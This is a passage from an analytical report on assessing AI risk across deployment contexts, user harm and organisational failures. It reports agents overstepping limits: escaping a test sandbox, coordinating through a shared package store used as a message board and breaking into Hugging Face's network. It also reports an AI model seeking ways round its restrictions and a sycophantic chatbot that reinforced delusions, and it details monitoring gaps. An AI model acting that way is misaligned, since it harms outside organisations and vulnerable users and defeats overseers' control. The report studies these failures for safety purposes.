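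A developer can also change what users get out of a model by changing the instructions around it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) compared versions of a chatbot built on one model. Some of the 802 American adults used a version with a structured workflow that gathered their medical background, explained what to expect from the appointment and helped them rank their questions for the doctor. Others used a version with minimal instructions. The structured versions helped people more, and all versions kept a high standard of medical safety. Google ran the study in its own app, and preparing for a visit is easier than deciding whether to make one. But everyone used the same underlying model, so this is cleaner evidence about context than a comparison across trials.

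A user's lack of skill can therefore lower one risk and raise another. It makes a novice who wants to build a weapon less dangerous to the public, but it endangers a patient, who may never get the right answer from the model even if the model has it. An assessor who marked down every test score to allow for unskilled users would underestimate the risk to the patient.

### Wide permissions and weak supervision

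Context can also make a model more dangerous than its developer's ordinary tests suggest. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and, as usual in its cyber tests, switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, directed at real people and organisations outside the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

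Nobody had asked for these actions, so this wasn't misuse. The agents had wide permissions, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The damage before that was limited mostly because a human reviewer outside AISI rejected the most serious attempt.

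AISI reported no matching runs without internet access, so the figure of 10 in 122 doesn't measure how much danger that access adds. An agent with no outside connection can't approach strangers unless it first breaks out of its test environment, so access clearly mattered. The choice of model mattered too. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs combined. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents understood that the people were real.

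OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar problem with a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model often looked for ways around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this, so the company paused internal access.

It then built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The old controls checked one action at a time, but a long task can consist of steps that each look acceptable and together produce something nobody would have approved. The new monitor checks the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

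OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. But OpenAI gave no counts, and it had both retrained the model and changed the monitoring, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the deployment context. The case is stronger evidence for starting with a small deployment, because OpenAI was monitoring a few users and could find an unforeseen hazard and withdraw access before a wider release.

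### Varying the context and the model separately

To find out how much a model and its deployment context each contribute to risk, a researcher has to change the context while keeping the model fixed, and then change the model while keeping the context fixed. Bousetouane (2026) did this with three of Meta's Llama models in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*. Software put the agents through staged adversarial scenarios from healthcare and finance, with no real patients or customers, and other language models graded the agents' replies.

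Each model worked in a weak context, with poor instructions, little reference material, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and in a strong one that improved on all of these. Over 10,000 turns of conversation, agents failed in 65.7% of turns in the weak context and 17.8% in the strong one.

| Model | Failures in weak context | Failures in strong context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 98.4% | 52.1% |
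| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.0% | 0.8% |

The middle model in a strong context failed far less often than the newest model in a weak one. Even in a strong context, the smallest model failed in more than half of its turns.

The scenarios were designed to cause failure, so these percentages don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. Bousetouane also changed every feature of the context at once, so it is unclear which one helped. None of the models is near today's frontier. The author's company develops the testing software.

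The paper also proposes a readiness index that combines an agent's behaviour in tests with scores for its context, legal compliance and governance. Bousetouane checked the index against a separate set of test scenarios, which 4 of the 12 combinations of model, context and industry passed. Bousetouane reports an AUC of 0.98 for the index and 0.80 for the behaviour score alone. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen combination that passed has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed.

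The scores printed in the paper contradict that comparison. All four combinations that passed have behaviour scores of at least 96, and all eight that failed have scores of about 52 or less, so the behaviour score separates them perfectly and its AUC should be 1.00. The agents were running in their contexts during the behaviour tests, so the scores already included the effect of the context. On these data, testing an agent in the set-up it will have in use works at least as well as scoring the set-up separately, and is simpler than the index.

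### From a workplace to a test

Before anyone can test an agent in its real set-up, they have to find out what that set-up is. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. In its invented example, a publicly owned rail operator wants an AI tool to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers, with a chatbot that lets hiring staff ask about each candidate.

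The team starts by asking what matters to the managers who will decide whether to adopt the tool, the staff who will use it or answer for its results, and applicants and others who stand to gain or lose from how the evaluation defines success. It also collects hiring policies, the vendor's documents and any logs. A language model can help summarise the paperwork, but the team usually has to ask the staff about time pressure and informal workarounds.

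The team records its findings in a Context Brief, which lists the people involved, the points where someone makes a decision, the constraints and habits of the workplace, the ways the tool could affect the outcome, and what the team still doesn't know. At the rail operator, hiring staff have many applications and little time, and they are getting used to trusting the tool's choice of top candidates.

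The team next turns each concern into something it can measure. If a manager worries that staff rely on the tool too much, the team defines over-reliance as a property and chooses signs of it, such as how often reviewers overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. Lastly, the team decides where the evidence has to come from. A computer test can show whether the tool ranks a set of applications sensibly, but the team has to observe reviewers at work to find out whether a hurried reviewer will question a bad ranking. For example, it could put a few deliberately poor rankings into a trial and count how many the reviewers correct.

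Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the whole procedure in a real deployment. They note that many organisations lack the skills to run it, that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that office politics can limit what people are willing to put on record. The brief also does not set a pass mark, so someone still has to decide how much over-reliance is acceptable.

### Field testing

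NIST has piloted a way of observing people as they use AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications and that NIST used three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators send the application a preset list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would in everyday life.

The tasks were mild: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary needs, and planning a trip. Some stood in for more serious problems. The spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. Each field tester chatted with an application about any topic they liked, then worked on the task until they had what they needed. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about whether the information seemed accurate, whether they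 trusted the application, and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. Trained annotators read the conversations and labelled problems.

NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and published three examples.

| Application | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
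| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The preset prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than they did with real users, and made the meal planner look riskier. One likely reason for the meal planner's result is that its prompts were awkward, such as one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". These results are single examples without margins of error, and each kind of test combines different questions, so only the large differences deserve attention.

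Users and annotators often disagreed. In field tests of the television guide, the risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' labels. For the other two applications, users saw less risk than annotators did. Barr likewise found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' assessments. A field test that relied on satisfied users would miss some things an expert would notice.

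According to NIST's plans for the programme, field testing can show which content people actually encounter, and how often and for whom it helps or harms. But the conditions are only "pseudo-real world", in the words of another NIST document, and testers have little at stake. A single session can't show effects that take months to appear, such as dependence on a chatbot. The method suits common, reversible harms, and no one could responsibly run a field test in which people try to build a weapon.

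### Too many contexts to test

A general-purpose model may have millions of users, who use it in ways its developer never imagined. Businesses build it into products and give it permissions the developer never sees. It seems unreasonable to ask the developer to assess all of this.

The developer can group contexts by the features that change the risk instead of testing every one. For an agent, these features might be access (chat only, the user's own files, or outside systems), supervision (two levels) and user skill (two levels), which gives 12 combinations. The developer can then concentrate on the most dangerous combinations that its product allows. It has to pick these separately for each kind of harm, since the worst case is an expert user for weapons but a novice for medical advice.

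Limiting an agent's permissions shortens the list of behaviours to assess, because assessors don't need to consider what it would do in outside systems it can't reach. AISI drew this lesson from its own incident and now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation.

Any grouping will leave something out, so the developer also has to monitor the model after release. The developer can use what it learns to forecast how the next model will behave, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI also tried this on 120,000 internal coding sessions with agents, using simulated tools in place of live systems.

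The assessment should be reopened when an agent gets a new tool or wider permissions, when a new group of customers starts using it, or when monitoring weakens. A more capable model is also a reason to reopen it, even if nothing else has changed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

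All of this depends on the developer keeping some control, and it has only part of that control when another company builds a product on its model. The developer can see the requests that reach its servers and can cut the customer off, but it may not know what the agent is connected to or whether anyone checks the agent's work. It could grant some permissions only to customers who supply that information.

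The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has almost no control over it after release. Users can remove the filters, add tools and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can't monitor what they do or recall the copies, so reassessing the model can still warn people but can't undo the release. The developer of a closed model has the same problem if someone steals its weights.

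Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer should assess it in the least protected plausible context, with expert users, added tools, further training and no filters. The developer can't count its own monitoring as a safeguard. If the model could help cause a catastrophe under those conditions, the argument for release has to rely on defences that other people run, and the developer would need evidence that those defences work.

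## Harm to the people who use AI systems

Most frontier threat models concern strangers, such as the owner of a hacked network. AI systems can also harm people much closer to them. These include users, people affected by someone else's use, such as the family of a man whose chatbot encourages his delusions, and workers who have to supervise AI output, such as a nurse who signs off automated advice. (A developer's own staff are a separate matter, because they also shape what the company releases.)

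A single bad answer can cause harm. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the child may fall ill within hours, and an evaluator could have found the error by asking the same question. Other harms build up with repeated use. A lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot, someone may grow surer of a false belief after a chatbot agrees with it for weeks, and a worker who only checks a machine's drafts may lose the skill of writing them.

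### Why tests of single exchanges miss harm that builds up

Tests of single exchanges can account for repetition alone. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 1% of its replies, whatever came before. Evaluators could measure that rate and calculate that someone who has 300 exchanges has a 95% chance of getting at least one such reply. The calculation fails if the rate rises as the conversation goes on, or if the replies change the user, and a test with no conversation history can't detect either effect.

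*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to test the effect of conversation history. The transcripts came from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, including delusional spirals, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's worrying behaviour. The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages, gave a model everything up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then graded the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

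When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After allowing for how the original chatbot had behaved, an extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm.

Newer models didn't reliably give fewer delusional replies. Among OpenAI's models, the share of such replies rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Google's newer or larger Gemini models showed no consistent improvement.

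Eighteen people can't represent all users, and the grading method was only 77.9% accurate against human labels. Some replies are hard for anyone to grade. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, a human rater noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Even with more transcripts and better grading, the method used by Moore and colleagues would be limited because the user's messages are fixed. It measures how a model behaves at each point in a spiral, but it can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation or what happens to the person.

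Each reply in a spiral can look harmless on its own. *AI Psychosis* (2026) includes a paraphrased conversation in which GPT-5 calls a figure named Mira vivid, then tells the user that something sounds more like memory than fantasy, and by the seventeenth turn calls it "deeply, unmistakably real". A grader who saw only one of these replies might think GPT-5 was encouraging a novelist. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) likewise argues that single-prompt tests can't detect a gradual decline.

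How much the chatbot contributes is less clear. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found initial evidence that users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, and suggested that chatbots may make people more preoccupied with a belief and more certain of it. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it. People who are already becoming ill may simply talk to chatbots more. Assessors can reasonably treat reinforced delusion as a hazard, but they can't yet say how often a delusion would not have developed or worsened without a chatbot.

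### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was clearly more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

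The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared data. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

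OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test measured how much people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with, so adding more users might only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong answer. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted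 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and A/B test results are good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and have volunteers try some models before general release.

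### A month of daily conversations

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

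On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence. With daily minutes of use held constant, people who used either voice finished less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences were small, with a coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point dependence scale for the engaging voice. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less dependent on the chatbot.

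Holding minutes constant also makes these comparisons harder to interpret. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. If a more appealing chatbot is harmful partly because people use it more, these comparisons leave out that part of the harm.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used the chatbot more because they were having a bad month. Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, so the study doesn't cover people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

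Four weeks is also a short time to observe dependence, and the participants all used GPT-4o under restrictions that ordinary users don't have. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a chatbot for practical decisions may lose confidence in their own decisions, but they did not test this or study workers who supervise AI. To find out whether supervising AI erodes a worker's skill, an employer would have to test the worker without the AI, once before the job changed and again months later.

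*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study, reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people. Participants who used a chatbot intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship at follow-up, but early companionship did not predict more intensive use later. This is consistent with ordinary heavy use turning into companionship, but the evidence is correlational.

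### Small rates and large numbers

A harm that is rare per user can still affect many people. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them each week, an illustrative rate. That is 120,000 people a week. The yearly total could be as low as 120,000 if the same people are harmed every week, or over 6 million if different people are harmed each week.

OpenAI has published related estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The head counts assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave in the month the estimates were published, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

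| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. More importantly, the first two rows count people in distress who use ChatGPT, many of whom would be in distress even if they didn't use it. To estimate harm, an assessor would need to know how many people got worse because of the chatbot and how many it helped.

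The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.

OpenAI published these figures along with an improved version of GPT-5. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, its automated grader rated 92% of the new version's responses as acceptable, up from 27% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses, a much smaller improvement. The two comparisons use different older models, so their results needn't match. But the automated result probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and almost any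 change to a model would improve its score on examples chosen that way.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, and began testing difficult long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model has to work out from the whole conversation that a user may be planning self-harm or violence, because typically no single message reveals it. It also describes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests.

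These tests are clearly better than tests of single exchanges, but they still measure only what the model writes or does. A model could pass all of them and still leave someone more isolated after a year of daily use. OpenAI would have to follow its users over time to find that out.

### Whether user harm belongs in a catastrophic-risk assessment

Frontier safety frameworks mostly leave these harms to a developer's other policies, and there is a good case for doing so. Harm to users happens often enough to produce complaints, news stories and lawsuits, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened produces none of these. If one assessment covered both, harm to users would tend to draw staff and attention away from catastrophic risks.

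The remedies differ too. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, but no one can recall a pathogen after its release. A rule strict enough for pathogens, such as halting development when a model crosses a threshold, would be excessive for flattery. Softening the rule to suit both would weaken protection against pathogens, the more serious harm.

The first argument for including user harm is that it can be severe. Moore and colleagues note that some of the delusional conversations journalists have documented came before a suicide or an act of violence. If 1 in 1,000 of the 120,000 people in the illustration died, there would be 120 deaths a week, or more than 6,000 a year. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues draw on covers harm to people, whether or not it happens all at once.

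Harm to users can also reveal poor release decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI based a release decision on reassuring numbers despite experts' unease. It could make the same mistake about a dangerous capability, where the consequences would be much harder to reverse. However, OpenAI has admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously and formally than the safety risks it was tracking, so the episode doesn't show how the stricter process performs.

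The disagreement depends partly on whether an assessor cares only about total harm. Thousands of separate injuries and one sudden disaster could have the same expected loss, but a developer can learn from the early injuries and prevent some of the later ones. That is a reason to handle the two kinds of harm differently, but not to ignore the injuries.

A sensible compromise is to assess different kinds of harm separately, each with its own thresholds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends something similar. It prioritises prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. It recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate, and pre-deployment tests with preset thresholds for consequences that may be widespread and hard to reverse.

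A developer might pause a rollout if signs of crisis became more common among users of the new model than among those still on the old one. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users normally shows such signs each week, and an update doubles that rate. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a week. An A/B test with a few thousand people might well record no cases at all. Together, the two larger groups would be only about 0.04% of 1.2 billion weekly users, so a large developer could make this comparison during a staged rollout. To detect slower harms such as dependence, it would have to keep the groups on separate models for months.

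The people running this track would also need the power to stop a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and testers who sensed that something was wrong, but it went ahead with the release. If a separate track could only give advice, a company could easily override its concerns in the same way.

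## Organisational risk in developers and deployers

Organisational risk comes from how an institution makes decisions, staffs its teams, configures its systems, reports and learns, whereas model risk comes from what a model can do and tends to do, whoever runs it. If two laboratories test the same model and one leaves its test machine online by mistake, the model risk is the same at both, but the laboratory that made the mistake has more organisational risk.

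Regulation can reduce organisational risk, but a company can obey every rule and still run its tests badly. California's SB-53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A developer can therefore make compliance easier by committing to less in its framework.

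Companies that use AI models but don't develop them also have organisational risk. For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent manage its appointments needs someone with the power to switch the agent off. A clerk who sees the agent cancelling the wrong appointments needs to know who that person is.

### The same model at two companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have the same model and run the same tests. One in ten of their planned releases has a serious fault, and testers at both companies find 80% of these faults. Alder's testers form an independent team that can stop a release, and they stop 90% of the faulty releases they identify. Birch's testers report to the head of the product, who has a launch date to meet and stops only 25% of the faulty releases they identify.

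Serious faults go out in 2.8% of Alder's releases (0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9)) and 8% of Birch's (0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25)). Now suppose both companies buy a better test.

| Share of faults that testers find | Faulty releases at Alder | Faulty releases at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

The better test roughly halves the risk at Alder but hardly changes it at Birch, where most warnings had no effect. OpenAI acted like Birch in April 2025, when it launched the sycophantic ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' unease.

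The example favours Alder. An independent team will sometimes stop a harmless release, and Birch's product head may know that a reported fault is trivial. Executives can also weaken an independent team by filling it with people who rarely object. Even so, a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the results.

Published frameworks don't clearly show which real companies resemble Alder. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve developers' frameworks and found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described a post similar to an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

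### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this activity to a research model it never meant to release, and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

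OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network traffic. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover an intruder's administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI takes the service offline |
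| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The set-up had a weakness that perhaps no single team saw in full. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and offline, but agents often need to install software. So it gave them access to Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages, partly so that they wouldn't have to contact the public internet directly. Because many agents used the same login and Artifactory could reach the internet, they had a common place to leave notes and a possible way to reach the internet themselves.

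The test also gave the agents a reason to look for one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had very large computing budgets and kept trying riskier approaches when they got stuck.

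OpenAI already monitored the private reasoning of the agents its staff used for coding, but had monitored agents in research and testing less closely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers conducting the evaluation.

The company also shared information poorly among its own staff. A team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. Yet the leaders responsible for the 5 July response either did not know it existed or did not understand why it mattered. They closed the security hole they knew about and rebuilt Artifactory. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

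The missed warning in May also affected the model. OpenAI kept training it while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and the training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. By July, OpenAI was testing a model that had practised some of the behaviour its staff had seen in May.

Warnings look clearer after an accident than before it. A test that asks models to hack will produce traffic that looks like hacking, and the on-call staff on 27 June may have seen many similar false alarms. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had found a serious compromise and OpenAI had not worked out how the agents were communicating or what that meant for containing them.

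Other organisations made the breach easier. Hugging Face users had left working credentials exposed on the internet, and a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application that anyone could access without logging in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In May, METR had published its Frontier Risk Report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent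 root-cause investigations*.

Evaluators also face organisational risk, as AISI's own incident showed. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

### How safe arrangements wear away

A company can start with good safety arrangements and lose them without anyone deciding to take more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The shuttles kept returning safely, so the damage came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

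AI developers could easily make the same mistake, much as AISI did when it was slow to reconsider internet access for its test agents. A run of safe releases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 20 releases without an accident, a company's true accident rate could still be as high as 17% per release, by the same binomial calculation used for failed tests. Even this estimate assumes the next model will be like the previous 20.

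Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions of their frameworks, without a clear justification. They recommend that companies log changes to the frameworks, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a weakening of the commitment.

Schedule pressure often shortens testing without anyone deciding to test less. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of training and four weeks of testing before a launch. If training takes two weeks longer and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose half their time. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after it opened the security incident in July. Two days is a short time to understand an unfamiliar failure, though the quick restart doesn't prove that a deadline was the reason.

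Overwork has a similar effect. If a monitor flags 100 agent runs a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, reviewers need 25 hours a day, slightly more than three people can work in eight-hour shifts. If one leaves, the other two have under ten minutes for each alert. They will probably close familiar-looking alerts quickly, and may miss a serious one. The person who left may also have been the only one who remembered why an old account still had administrator rights.

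Staff can create risks by mistake or on purpose. An engineer might give an agent extra permissions for an afternoon and forget to remove them, or might copy a model's weights and sell them. Requiring a second person to approve such access helps in both cases, if that person has time to look at the request.

Personal incentives can affect launch decisions even when everyone is honest. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is also one of its co-founders, and that the company was planning to sell shares to the public. A co-founder may find it easier than a hired risk officer to stop a launch, but generally has more to gain from going ahead.

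### Are such accidents inevitable?

Researchers who study complex organisations have two main theories of accidents. One comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding a safety device to such a system also adds another part that can interact with the rest.

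The rival theory comes from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. Their examples of high-reliability organisations included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. People in these organisations treated small failures as signs of larger ones, trained constantly, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decisions. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior.

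If Perrow is right, even careful AI laboratories will have serious accidents, and adding more monitors and filters will sometimes create new ways to fail. The remedy would be to simplify the systems, add slack to them, or give up some tests. If the Berkeley researchers are right, laboratories that investigate small anomalies and let junior staff stop a run should have noticeably fewer accidents than others.

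The July breach gives each side some support. Artifactory fits Perrow's theory closely, since OpenAI used it partly to limit the agents' internet access, and it became their main way out. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to gaining control across several groups of machines, which left people little time to react.

But the Berkeley researchers have the better explanation for the weeks before the breach. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the first intrusion into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had plenty of slack, but did not use it. A carrier crew that found an unexplained object on the deck would have stopped flying until they knew what it was.

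The advice of high reliability theorists may be hard to follow in an AI laboratory. Aircraft carrier crews repeat similar operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while an AI developer works with a new model every few months. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high reliability theory and Charles Perrow's normal accident theory against the history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. On this evidence, a laboratory should try to become more reliable but also assume that it will sometimes fail.

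Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that most developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organisations should coordinate when prevention fails. In public health, by contrast, international rules require countries to report certain events within a fixed time. Hugging Face and OpenAI spent several days investigating the same incident separately. A shared reporting channel might have shortened their investigations, although OpenAI would first have had to notice what its agents were doing.

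### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's most important change may be that it now expects on-call staff to justify continuing a test after an alarm. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions should notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

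OpenAI is also deciding in advance who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, which it evidently needs. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but six days later OpenAI shut down another version it had since identified. Other changes include stronger isolation for risky code and much tighter limits on network access.

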